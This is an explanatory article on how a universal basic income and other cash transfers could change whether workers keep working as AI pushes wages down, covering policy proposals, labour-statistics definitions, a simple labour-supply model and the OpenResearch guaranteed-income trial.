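# Universal basic income and labour-force exit: how transfers change the response of workers to falling wages

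## What a basic income is and how a country counts who is working

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no means test or work requirement. Economists and politicians have argued for decades about how much less people would work if they received it. Automation through artificial intelligence (AI) may lower what many people can earn just as governments start to consider a UBI, which raises the question of who would keep working if wages fell and everyone received one.

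A worker whose pay drops can work longer hours to make up the loss, or look for a better job. She can also leave the labour force, which means neither having a job nor looking for one. To leave, she needs another source of money, such as a partner's pay, savings, a pension or a disability benefit. A basic income would give every adult one more such source.

### The debate about AI and basic income

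Much of the current interest in basic income comes from the people who build AI. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, governments will probably have to support a significant part of the workforce for the long term. He suggested UBI as one way to do this, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He would start with policies that keep people in jobs, such as wage insurance, which compensates workers who have to take a lower-paying job. Wage insurance and a basic income would both help a worker whose wage has fallen, but only the basic income would continue if she stopped working.

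Elon Musk goes much further. At the White House in September 2026 he predicted that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance and a "universal high income", as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him as expecting work to become optional within 10 to 20 years. Knight, who writes for the Basic Income Earth Network, which campaigns for the policy, also reports a partial retreat by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. This change matters less than it seems for the decision to work, because a dividend from a public fund, like a basic income, is unearned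 income, meaning income a person receives whether or not they work.

The more detailed proposals either save basic income for severe disruption or choose another transfer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* matches its recommendations for the US government to three levels of disruption: roughly 5% unemployment, 10%, and unprecedented unemployment. It includes basic income only at the last level, alongside sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing, and the company says it is less certain about the right answers there. At Google DeepMind, Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, compared eleven policies on criteria such as feasibility and how well each would hold up across different scenarios. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at all or nearly all mental work.) A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title covers twenty-four policies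 and recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people less as they earn more. Its ranking comes from an automated, multi-agent evaluation, so it is not evidence of how workers would respond.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to upheaval in the labour market. By October he had dropped the phrase, which he thought carried too much baggage, but he still wanted to look closely at the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He would tax AI business to pay for retraining and for rebuilding the labour market. At a government digital summit a few weeks later, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether the country would need a basic income. The official answer from his party, the Christian Democrats,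 would have been no. Merz replied that he had been cautious and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about many of these questions, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*. Mureithi (2026), writing in English in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security*, gives a stronger version, in which Merz acknowledges that basic income deserves serious consideration.

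The official German forecast is also milder than the talk of abundance. Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. The total number of jobs would barely change, and the problem is whether the people who lose the old jobs can do the new ones, and at what pay.

Mureithi distinguishes between a basic income as a safety net for people whom AI has put out of work and a basic income as everyone's share of the wealth that AI creates, owed equally to people with and without jobs. The distinction matters a good deal for who keeps working. If the payments begin only once there is little paid work left, few people will have a job to give up. If they begin while wages are falling and employers are still hiring, millions of people will be able to choose between a worse-paid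 job and no job.

### Three kinds of transfer

People often use "basic income" loosely for several different policies. A *UBI* is regular, unconditional cash paid to everyone. A *guaranteed income* is also regular and unconditional, but it goes to a selected group, usually people on low incomes and usually for a limited time. Most recent American "basic income" trials tested a guaranteed income. A *negative income tax* sets an income floor and withdraws the payment at a set rate as the recipient earns more.

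Suppose each scheme pays $1,000 a month to a person with no earnings, and the negative income tax withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. The table shows total monthly income at three levels of earnings. It also includes a strict means-tested benefit, which tops up incomes below $1,000 to that amount, and a UBI with a 25% tax on all earnings to help pay for it.

| Scheme | Earns nothing | Earns $1,000 | Earns $3,000 |
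|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | $0 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| UBI, ignoring the taxes that pay for it | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Guaranteed income, for a person in the selected group | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Guaranteed income, for everyone else | $0 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Negative income tax, 50% withdrawal | $1,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Strict means-tested top-up | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
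| UBI with a 25% tax on earnings | $1,000 | $1,750 | $3,250 |

For a person in the selected group, a guaranteed income works like a UBI while it lasts, though someone earning $3,000 might well be paid too much to be selected. Under the negative income tax, the $3,000 earner gets nothing, because the $1,000 payment shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned and reaches zero at earnings of $2,000.

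A UBI and a negative income tax are more alike than they look. If a country gives everyone $1,000 and taxes all earnings at 50%, a person earning $1,000 ends up with $1,500, the same as under the negative income tax. The two schemes give the same result for anyone earning up to $2,000. Above that, a UBI recipient pays more in tax than she receives, and under the negative income tax people with higher incomes must also pay, through whatever taxes fund it. The main practical difference is that a UBI sends money to everyone and collects much of it back.

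The row that ignores taxes is therefore a simplification, though a common one. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by Trammell and Ho, sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution and sets aside how the state would raise the revenue. That is a fair way to compare designs, but predictions of how much people work need to include taxes, since a tax on earnings changes how much a worker gains from a job.

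### Employed, unemployed or neither

Most rich countries measure work with a regular household survey. In the United States, interviewers for the Current Population Survey contact tens of thousands of households each month and ask about people aged 16 and over, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. They ask what each person did during a particular week, and statisticians assign a category from the answers, so people don't have to decide whether to call themselves unemployed.

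A person is *employed* if, in the survey's reference week, she did at least one hour of work for pay or profit, was away from her job on holiday or sick, or worked 15 or more unpaid hours in a family business. A person is *unemployed* if she had no job, was available to start one and had actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. Workers on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count as unemployed even if they have not looked. Everyone else is *out of the labour force*, including people too ill to work and most retired people, full-time students and parents at home.

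Looking for work means doing something that could lead directly to a job offer, such as sending an application, contacting an employer or employment agency, or asking friends about openings. Reading job advertisements without answering any does not count, nor does taking a training course. So a man who wants a job but gave up applying two months ago because nobody replied is out of the labour force. The headline US unemployment rate excludes him, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes wider measures that include people like him if they looked within the past year.

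European surveys use much the same definitions, which come from the International Labour Organization. Germany also publishes a count of people registered as unemployed with the employment agency, who may work up to 15 hours a week and stay on the register. This is one reason the two German figures differ. News reports often use the register count.

Three rates follow from the survey categories:

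- Participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ adult population
- Unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)
- Employment rate = employed ÷ adult population

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs, 30 are looking for work and 370 are doing neither. The labour force is 630, so the participation rate is 63%, and the employment rate is 60%. The unemployment rate is 30 out of 630, or 4.8%. It excludes the other 370, and a worker who quits and does not look for another job joins them without being counted as unemployed.

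If many displaced workers stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would understate the damage. That is a problem for any plan that starts paying only when unemployment is high. Anthropic calls high unemployment the strongest single signal that much of society is missing out on AI's gains, but adds that governments should also watch participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income.

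The categories also depend on what people did, not on their reasons. A woman who is content to live on a basic income and a woman who stopped applying for jobs after fifty rejections both count as out of the labour force. Interviewers ask people in this group whether they want a job, but the answer does not change their category.

### How a payment can change the amount people work

Economists split the response to a change in pay or benefits into two parts. Suppose a care assistant who earns $20 an hour inherits a flat that brings in $1,000 a month in rent. Her hourly pay has not changed, but she may drop her Saturday shift because she can now pay the bills without it. This is the *income effect*, the change in work that comes from being richer or poorer while the reward for an extra hour stays the same.

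Now suppose that she inherits nothing, a new tax takes $5 out of every $20 she earns, and the government sends her a lump sum just large enough to keep her standard of living where it was. An hour off used to cost her $20 and now costs $15, so she will probably take more hours off. This is the *substitution effect*, the change in how much someone works when the reward for an extra hour changes but their standard of living does not.

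A pay cut from $20 to $15 an hour gives a worker a reason to work less, because she gives up less pay for each hour off, and a reason to work more, because she is poorer. Economic theory alone does not determine which effect is larger, and the balance depends partly on how much income she has besides her wages.

A pure basic income, leaving aside the taxes that pay for it, has only an income effect. The payment is the same whether a person works no hours or sixty, so an extra hour still adds her full $20 wage. Means-tested benefits also make her richer when she is out of work, but they reduce what she gains by working. In the table, a person who takes a $1,000 job gains nothing under the strict top-up and $500 under the negative income tax.

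The taxes that fund a UBI also reduce the reward for work for everyone who earns. With the 25% tax, a person on $3,000 a month is $250 better off overall and keeps 75 cents of each extra dollar. The extra income and the lower reward both push her towards less work. A person on $5,000 also keeps 75 cents of each extra dollar, but she ends up with $4,750, and being poorer than before gives her a reason to work more. The effect of a UBI also depends on what it replaces. If the taxed UBI replaces the strict top-up, the person who takes the $1,000 job gains $750, where before she gained nothing. She has more reason to take a job than she did under the old system, though others may work less.

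People can respond on two margins. The *extensive margin* is whether a person works at all, and the *intensive margin* is how many hours she works if she does. Many jobs come only with fixed hours, and the costs of working, such as commuting and childcare, do not shrink much with a shorter week, so many people can realistically choose only between the whole job and none. The three official rates reflect only the extensive margin, because one hour of paid work makes a person employed. If a care assistant goes from 40 hours to 25, none of the rates changes, and her response appears only in figures for hours and earnings.

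No country has yet paid a generous, permanent, tax-funded basic income to its whole population while automation was pushing wages down, so each kind of evidence covers only part of the question. In a cash trial, researchers usually pick the recipients at random, which makes it fairly clear what the money did, but the payments end after a few years, recipients do not pay for them through higher taxes, and the payments barely affect local wages. Lottery prizes, public dividends and pensions can give people money for much longer, sometimes for life, but mostly to people whose wages were not collapsing. The history of regions and occupations where pay did fall is hard to interpret because benefits, health and the local economy were often changing at the same time. Economic models can combine the transfer, the taxes and the falling wage, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions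 about how people respond, many of which come from the trials and prizes. Official statistics cover the whole population and can show that people have left work, but rarely why.

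## How a transfer and a falling wage act together on the decision to work

How a worker responds to a pay cut depends on her other income, and a very simple example can show roughly how much. In the example, one person can work as many hours as she likes at a single hourly wage, pays no tax, and receives the same transfer whether or not she works.

### A worker who chooses her own hours

A care assistant has 100 hours a week to divide between paid work and free time, after sleep and other necessities. She needs $200 a week to live. Her wage is w dollars an hour, she works h hours, and she receives a weekly transfer of T dollars, so her weekly income is wh + T. Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to situations she likes better. Hers is:

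ln(wh + T − 200) + 1.5 ln(100 − h)

The first part covers the money she has left after necessities, and the second covers her free hours. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar or free hour worth a little less to her than the one before. The 1.5 sets how much she cares about free time compared with money.

She will keep adding hours as long as the pay from one more hour is worth more to her than the free time it uses up. One more hour brings in w dollars, each worth 1/(wh + T − 200) to her, and costs a free hour worth 1.5/(100 − h). At her best choice the two sides are equal:

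w/(wh + T − 200) = 1.5/(100 − h)

Multiplying out gives w(100 − h) = 1.5(wh + T − 200). Collecting the terms in h gives 2.5wh = 100w − 1.5(T − 200), and dividing by 2.5w gives her hours:

h = 40 − 0.6(T − 200)/w

If the result is below zero, she does not work. The table shows her weekly hours at three wages.

| Weekly transfer | Wage $25 | Wage $15 | Wage $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 44.8 | 48 | 52 |
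| $200 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| $500 | 32.8 | 28 | 22 |

Without a transfer, the worker puts in more hours as her wage falls, because she needs $200 a week for necessities. Earning that takes 8 hours at $25 an hour and 20 hours at $10. A $200 transfer covers her necessities, and she works 40 hours at any wage. A $500 transfer leaves her $300 after necessities. As her wage falls from $25 to $10, each hour of work adds less to that $300 but still takes an hour of her free time, so she cuts her hours from 32.8 to 22. At $4.50 an hour she stops working.

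So the transfer can reverse the response to a pay cut. If it is smaller than the $200 she needs to live on, falling wages make her work more. If it is larger, they make her work less and eventually leave her job. The turning point does not depend on the 1.5, the weight she gives to free time. A person with a different weight would work different hours but would still switch at $200. If automation made food and housing cheaper, she would need less than $200, and a smaller transfer would be enough to reverse the response.

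The two effects from the previous section explain the switch. Corak (2018), in *The static model of labour supply*, writes the response to a wage change as a substitution effect plus the person's hours multiplied by the effect of extra income on work. The next table applies this rule to a small pay cut from $15 and shows the change in weekly hours per dollar cut.

| Weekly transfer | Hours at $15 | Substitution effect | Income effect | Net change |
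|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 48 | −1.4 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| $200 | 40 | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| $500 | 28 | −1.9 | +1.1 | −0.8 |

A $1 cut in the hourly wage costs someone who works 48 hours a week $48, and someone with a large transfer who works 28 hours only $28. The second person loses less, so she has less reason to work more to make up the loss. She also already has more free time, which in this example makes her more willing to give up work for more of it.

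A fixed transfer also becomes larger relative to potential earnings as wages fall. Economists can measure this with the transfer-to-wage ratio, the transfer divided by what the same person could earn by working. For a 40-hour week, a $500 weekly transfer has a ratio of 0.5 at $25 an hour and 1.25 at $10 an hour.

The example almost certainly exaggerates how much people would cut back on work. The care assistant earns 60 cents less for each extra dollar of transfer, so her marginal propensity to earn (the change in earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income) is −0.6. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Basic income and labor supply* that most earlier studies of cash transfers found small effects on work or none.

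### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The logarithm implies that an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to the care assistant when her spending above the $200 doubles. If it became worth a quarter as much instead, the turning point would be $200 plus her earnings, so a person earning $400 a week would work more after a pay cut unless her transfer was above $600. If the value of an extra dollar fell by only about 30%, anyone earning more than $400 a week would cut her hours after a pay cut even without a transfer. In all of these versions, a larger transfer pushes people towards working less when pay falls, but the turning point could be anywhere from zero to several times the cost of living.

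*Labor supply with Friedman-Savage preferences* generalizes this point. In its model, people work more as pay falls where their relative risk aversion is high, and less where it is low. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money loses its value to a person as she gets richer.

Sharif (2000), in *Inverted "S"*, reviewed the literature on long hours at very low pay and concluded that they were distress sales of labour, because people paid below a subsistence wage have to work more to survive. Economists had once treated these hours as a puzzle, and some put them down to a "perverse mentality" among the poor. In Sharif's account, hours fall as wages rise from very low levels, then rise with the wage, then fall again once people are well paid, which gives a curve like a backwards S. Nakamura and Murayama (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of the Inverted S‐Shaped Labor Supply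 Curve*, derived that shape by combining a subsistence level with free time that becomes harder to swap for goods as people get richer. The care assistant's utility function has only the subsistence level, so without a transfer her hours fall towards 40 as her wage rises.

Data on hours fit the example fairly well. In *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2017) compared household surveys from 49 countries and found that adults work an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 19.0 in the richest third. Within most countries, better-paid workers work fewer hours, but in the richest countries hours are flat or rise with the wage. One would expect this pattern if people in poor countries have little to live on except their pay. However, rich countries differ in many other ways, and comparing well-paid and badly paid people cannot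 show how one worker responds when her own pay falls. Bick and co-authors also built a model to explain the gap between countries and attributed most of it to income effects.

Dessing (2008), in *The S‐shaped labor supply schedule*, looked at whether people in industrialised countries work more when wages are low. Dessing concluded that welfare systems somewhat obscure this pattern, but that it still seems relevant when real wages are falling.

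### Jobs with fixed hours

Few employers would let the care assistant drop from 32.8 hours to 28 and then to 22. Suppose she can only have a 40-hour job or none. If she turns it down, she has T − 200 dollars to spare and 100 free hours. If she takes it, she has 40w + T − 200 dollars to spare and 60 free hours. She takes the job if:

ln(40w + T − 200) + 1.5 ln 60 ≥ ln(T − 200) + 1.5 ln 100

Moving the free-time terms to one side and removing the logarithms gives 40w + T − 200 ≥ 2.15(T − 200), because (100/60) to the power 1.5 is about 2.15. Her reservation wage, the lowest wage she would accept, is therefore about 0.0288(T − 200). If working also costs her $60 a week in fares and childcare, her reservation wage rises by $1.50 an hour.

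| Weekly transfer | Reservation wage | With $60 a week in work costs |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2.88 | $4.38 |
| $400 | $5.76 | $7.26 |
| $500 | $8.64 | $10.14 |
| $600 | $11.52 | $13.02 |

A larger transfer makes the pay matter less to her, but the job still takes 40 hours. Each extra $100 a week in transfers therefore raises her reservation wage by $2.88.

Fixed hours make the response to a falling wage abrupt instead of gradual. With a $500 transfer and free choice of hours, the care assistant would reduce her hours as the wage fell and still work 20 at $9. If the job is all-or-nothing, she works 40 hours at $9 and none at $8.50. Work costs make her stop at a higher wage, and with $60 of them she would already refuse $10.

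People have different reservation wages, so a steady fall in pay would lead them to leave work gradually rather than all at once. In *The Aggregate Labor Supply Curve at the Extensive Margin*, Mui and Schoefer (2019) measure how close each person is to leaving with the "reservation wedge", the percentage change in potential earnings that would make her indifferent between working and not working. With a $500 transfer and no work costs, a care assistant on $10 would leave after a pay cut of about 14%, while a nurse on $25 with the same preferences would stay until she had lost 65%. If all wages fell by 20%, only the care assistant would leave.

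The reservation wage formula works only for transfers above $200, because below that the worker cannot get by without a job. Miller (2025), in *Separate needs for the leisure-consumption choice*, covers that range with a different utility function, in which extra money becomes more valuable as a person approaches subsistence and less valuable after that. In this model, the reservation wage falls as unearned income rises towards subsistence, then rises as income increases further. A small payment to someone in deep poverty could therefore make her more willing to take a job. Miller derives this result mathematically and does not test it on workers, but it is a reason not to assume that every transfer raises the reservation wage.

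Some models of automation leave out income effects. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), people work if the wage covers their personal cost of working, whatever other income they have. The benchmark model in *Burning the Bridge* (2026) keeps the reservation wage fixed when a universal grant changes. These assumptions make it easier to study how automation affects wages, but they imply that no transfer, however large, could lead anyone to stop working. Bernhard and colleagues point out that without income effects an unconditional basic income has no effect on the labour market.

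### Ways a transfer can increase work

So far the care assistant has received no benefit other than her transfer, but in most rich countries a basic income would replace some existing benefit. The next table compares four schemes that each pay her $500 a week when she has no job. It shows how much she gains under each by taking a 40-hour job at $15 an hour, with no work costs.

| Scheme | Weekly gain from the $15 job | Reservation wage |
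|---|---|---|
| Strict means-tested top-up to $500 | $100 | $21.14 |
| Negative income tax, 50% withdrawal | $300 | $17.27 |
| UBI with a 25% tax on earnings | $450 | $11.52 |
| UBI, ignoring taxes | $600 | $8.64 |

If she had been living on the strict top-up, a UBI of the same size would make her willing to work for much less. A UBI larger than the top-up it replaced could raise the lowest wage she would accept. If the old top-up had been only $250, her reservation wage would have been $7.69, and the taxed UBI would raise it to $11.52.

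This comparison matters because many proposals would pay more than the benefits they replace. Green (2023), in *Basic Income and the Labour Market*, examined a Canadian proposal for an income floor of $20,000 a year, withdrawn at 50 cents for each dollar earned. In British Columbia, people on welfare keep their first $500 of monthly earnings and then lose a dollar of benefit for each further dollar they earn. Green calculated the share of pay that a single adult without a job would lose to taxes and reduced benefits by taking one. Before any tax rise to fund the floor, that share would be bigger than under the current system for jobs paying up to $6,000 a year, smaller for jobs paying between $6,000 and almost $20,000, and bigger for jobs paying more. Using a range of Canadian estimates of how people respond, Green predicts that total hours worked in the province would fall by between 0.6%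 and 1.7%.

Some people work more when they lose less of a benefit as they earn. Green cites Chris and Craig Riddell's re-analysis of Mincome, a guaranteed income trial in Manitoba in the 1970s. Among single mothers who had been on welfare, or probably had been, the payments raised the probability of working by 14% and hours by 30%. In a similar trial in Denver, single mothers who already had jobs cut their hours.

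Cash can also pay for what a person needs before she can take a job, such as a nursery deposit or a car repair. The effect may rise in steps as the transfer grows. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2020), in *Exit strategy or exit trap?*, give the example of a single mother who could get a different job only by moving away from her parents, who look after her child for free. A basic income does not help her change jobs until it is large enough to pay for other childcare.

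A transfer can also make a small job worth taking. Without one, 15 hours at $10 leaves the care assistant $50 short of what she needs, so the job is worth taking only if she can find a second. With a transfer of $200 a week, she can live on the one job. Supporters such as the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs see this as an advantage of basic income, because it would let people take part-time work, or work they enjoy that pays badly.

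A transfer can also let a worker take longer to look for a good job without leaving the labour force. Bernhard and colleagues built a model in which job offers arrive at random and a worker accepts any offer above a certain quality. In one version, where people care only about the present, a small basic income makes them choosier, but a large enough one makes them less choosy. Once they have plenty of cash, they care less about pay and more about pleasant work or a short commute, which only a job can provide. They conclude that theory cannot settle whether a basic income would lengthen or shorten job searches.

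### Whether the option to leave raises wages

Supporters of basic income often welcome a higher reservation wage. If a care assistant will not work for less than $8.64 an hour, an employer who pays $8 has to raise her pay or do without her. The philosopher Karl Widerquist calls this the power to say no. In *Basic Income as Power to the People*, he says that employers should be able to make offers that people accept even when they are free to refuse. In The MIT Press Reader's *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, he writes that any unconditional grant large enough to live on lets poorer people refuse employment, and that supporters make a mistake when they try to argue this away.

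Birnbaum and De Wispelaere doubt that the power to say no would help people in insecure jobs much. They distinguish leaving the labour force from what they call strategic exit, in which a worker threatens to quit to get better terms, from this employer or another. For the threat to work, she has to be legally free to leave, have a comparable job to go to, and have money to live on in between. A basic income provides only the money. If she quits, she may lose pension rights and insurance that come with the job, and a spell of unemployment can harm her later career. She might have to move away from family who help her, and she may value her colleagues or feel ashamed to be out of work. Her employer will know most of this, so her threat will often not be credible.

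Birnbaum and De Wispelaere also argue that a basic income could leave such workers worse off, a case they first made in *Basic Income in the Capitalist Economy* (2016). Funding it may mean cutting other programmes that also make it easier to leave a bad job. A payment that makes it easier to live on low-paid part-time work also encourages employers to offer more of it. Workers who bargain alone may put less effort into unions, which did much to win the benefits people fall back on today. And when jobs are scarce, employers can replace anyone who quits. This last argument matters most if AI reduces the demand for labour, because a basic income that would support a worker between jobs in good times could then become her only income.

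Some evidence from the Manitoba town of Dauphin, where Mincome offered a guaranteed income to all residents, points the other way. The sociologist David Calnitsky tested two views, summarised by BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network: that a guaranteed income subsidises employers who pay badly, or that it makes workers scarcer and pulls wages up. He found that wages rose on advertised vacancies and for new hires in Dauphin, while firms elsewhere reported no growth in advertised wages and slower growth for new hires. Job applications in Dauphin fell. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere accept these results but explain them differently. They think some people, mainly young parents and teenagers finishing school, worked less or quit, and employers in a small town had to pay more to replace them. If so, wages rose because people left work, without anyone having to threaten to leave.

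*Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, gives stronger evidence against the bargaining argument. It uses four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria to test whether better benefits raise wages. In the standard bargaining model, a worker and an employer split the gain from the job, and an extra dollar of benefit should raise wages by 24 to 48 cents. In Austria, wages rose by less than one cent per extra dollar, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than three cents. The results were the same for low-paid workers and for people who had recently been unemployed. A basic income differs from unemployment benefit because it would have no time limit and a worker could not lose it by quitting. Even so, the result makes it hard to rely on bargaining alone to raise wages.

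Green used a version of the bargaining model to compare a basic income with Canadian welfare, and found that the lowest wages could fall under a basic income. A worker who keeps part of her basic income gains more from a badly paid job than one who loses her welfare by taking it, and the employer can take some of that gain by paying her less. Wages somewhat higher up the scale would rise. In the model, a basic income also doesn't give firms any more reason to improve unpleasant jobs. An employer improves conditions if that costs less than the extra pay workers demand to accept bad ones, and the transfer changes neither amount.

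Researchers have only recently started to test the power to say no directly. In *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option*, Howard and Mathur describe two pilots in India and Bangladesh that they believe are the first to do so. Over two years, the pilots combined unconditional cash with help from community organisers. Workers gained power, some partly left bad jobs, and the pilots supported collective organisation. Howard and Mathur still doubt that a basic income alone would fundamentally change labour relations, and it is hard to separate the effect of the cash from that of the organisers.

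If a basic income raised wages, it could also speed up automation. Green notes that higher wages give firms a reason to replace workers with technology. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere expect some employers to respond to a shortage of workers in the same way. They add that a basic income might make layoffs more socially acceptable, including layoffs of people who wanted to keep their jobs.

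## Cash trials in the United States since 2017

The care assistant in the example earns 60 cents less for every extra dollar she receives. In the most thorough recent American trial, people on low incomes earned about 16 cents less for every dollar they received, or 28 cents less counting the rest of the household. Trials of this kind measure the income effect almost on its own, unlike the US government's trials in the 1970s, in which the payment shrank as people earned more.

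### The OpenResearch trial

In November 2020 two non-profit organisations, one in Texas and one in Illinois, began paying 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month, without conditions, for three years. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. A random draw decided who got the larger sum. The study is a project of OpenResearch, a non-profit lab founded by Sam Altman. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects on work. Pathways to Work, a US government website that grades research on employment programmes, rates the study's design "High".

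Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had 2019 household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. The average household income was about $29,900 a year, so $1,000 a month raised it by 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job, 57% lived with children and 20% had a bachelor's degree. They came from ten counties in and around Dallas and nine in and around Chicago, some urban and some rural. Most had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, so few can have joined hoping to live on the money. The organisers left out people on federal disability benefits or in subsidised housing, because the cash might have made them lose that support.

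University of Michigan interviewers surveyed participants roughly 18 and 30 months after payments began, and 97% and 96% took part. Participants also completed short online surveys and used a phone app to record their activities in 15-minute blocks on randomly chosen days. For the 87.5% of participants who agreed, the researchers could also search the quarterly earnings records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies. The main estimates give the most weight to 2023, when the pandemic mattered least.

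Vivalt and colleagues have revised their results several times. An early abstract put the loss of individual income at about $2,000 a year. The September 2025 revision put it at $1,800, with employment down 3.9 percentage points and an income elasticity of participation of −0.16. The newest version, from January 2026, has the same income loss, but employment is down 4.1 points and the elasticity is −0.19. The table uses the January estimates, with control-group averages mostly from the September version.

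| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the extra $950 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Employed (surveys and employer records combined) | 63% | −4.1 points |
| Participant's weekly hours, counting people without a job as zero | 30 | −1.3 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | 41 | −2.5 |
| Participant's yearly income, without the transfer | about $33,000 | −$1,800 |
| Household's yearly income, without the transfer | about $48,000 | −$3,200 |
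| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | +0.8 months |

Employment fell by an estimated 4.1 points from 63%, or about 6.5%, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. The extra money came to roughly a third of a participant's income, which gives an elasticity of −0.19. This means that when unearned income rises by 1% of a person's total income, the share of people working falls by 0.19%. The marginal propensity to earn is −0.16, which is the $1,800 divided by the extra $11,400 a year. That assumes people spent the money as it came in. If they had saved $5,000 of it over the three years, the most that Vivalt and colleagues think plausible, the figure would be about −0.18.

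Most of the response came from people stopping work instead of cutting their hours, as in the example with fixed hours. If 4.1% of participants gave up a 40-hour job, average hours would fall by 1.6 a week, slightly more than the drop measured in the surveys. People mostly left their main job, and few of the lost hours came from dropping a second one. At the start, 44% of participants with a job said they would rather work more or fewer hours, so many of them probably couldn't choose their hours.

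In the surveys, employment rose in both groups, from 59% before the payments to an average of 74% later in the control group, and from 58% to about 72% among recipients. Some of the gap therefore comes from recipients who would have taken a job without the money, rather than from recipients who quit.

Vivalt and colleagues call the 4.1 points a fall in labour market participation, but they measure the employment rate, so the figure includes recipients who had no job and were looking for one. There seem to have been many of these, since recipients were more likely than the control group to be looking for work and to have applied for a job, though they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group's 5.5. In the September revision, the payments are estimated to have added 0.8 months to the time people had been without a job when they answered a survey, and 0.6 months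 to the time they had been unemployed. Participation, as statisticians define it, therefore probably fell by less than 4.1 points.

The trial's payments lengthened spells without work, but by much less than research on unemployment benefit implies for a payment of similar size. A person with the participants' average earnings could expect about $200 a week in unemployment benefit, close to the extra $950 a month in the trial. Unlike the trial's payments, unemployment benefit stops when a person takes a job.

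Partners, who received no payment of their own, seem to have cut their hours about as much as participants did. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026), in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, found little change in how the same households divided work between partners, which fits with both working slightly less. The result for partners is less certain than the others because the researchers had not planned the test in advance, and it is not statistically significant after their correction for the number of outcomes they examined. It still matters for a UBI, under which a couple would receive two payments.

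### What recipients did with the time

According to the phone diaries, recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and some of the rest on travel other than commuting. The diaries rule out even small changes in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients were not significantly more likely to finish a degree or start a business, though those in their twenties may have studied a little more. They reported greater life satisfaction in the first year, but most of the gain had disappeared by the second.

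Vivalt and colleagues also found that the money did not improve job quality, based on 35 combined measures that included pay, benefits, stability and treatment by managers. Hourly pay was 13 cents lower among recipients, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. This is evidence against the idea that cash lets people hold out for better jobs, at least within three years. Recipients also reported no fewer obstacles to working, such as a lack of transport or childcare.

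In the September revision, recipients' reservation wages did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against the fixed-hours example, in which a larger transfer raises the reservation wage, because the survey asked about an imaginary job. Recipients were also somewhat more likely to insist on interesting work or flexible hours, which can rule out a job just as low pay can, though that difference could be chance. Vivalt and colleagues collected forecasts from 43 members of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American economists. On average, the forecasters came fairly close on employment, but they wrongly predicted that pay would rise and that recipients would be less likely to look for work.

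In the control group, 28% of people reported a health problem or disability that limited the work they could do. The share was 4.2 percentage points higher among recipients, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the final interviews. Recipients may have reported more problems because they saw doctors more often and received diagnoses. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that some people without a job might describe themselves as disabled to avoid the stigma of not working.

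### Why surveys and employer records disagree

In the surveys, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely than the control group to have a job, but in the employer records the gap was 6.6 points. Critics and supporters of basic income could each cite the figure that suits them, so the reason for the difference matters.

Employer records and surveys count different work. The records leave out most self-employed people, independent contractors and gig workers. In the September revision, 61% of the control group were employed according to the records, against 74% according to the surveys. Recipients who swapped formal jobs for delivery driving would therefore appear in the records to have stopped working. Vivalt and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of a shift into gig or temporary work.

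The records and the surveys also cover different people. Not everyone agreed to have their records searched, and the researchers could match only about 70% of those who did, so the records cover fewer than two-thirds of the participants. The surveys cover nearly everyone but depend on what people choose to report. In a companion study, recipients came to value work more and to think less well of people who don't work, so some may have been reluctant to admit that they had stopped. Ordinary mistakes in survey answers would also tend to shrink the measured gap.

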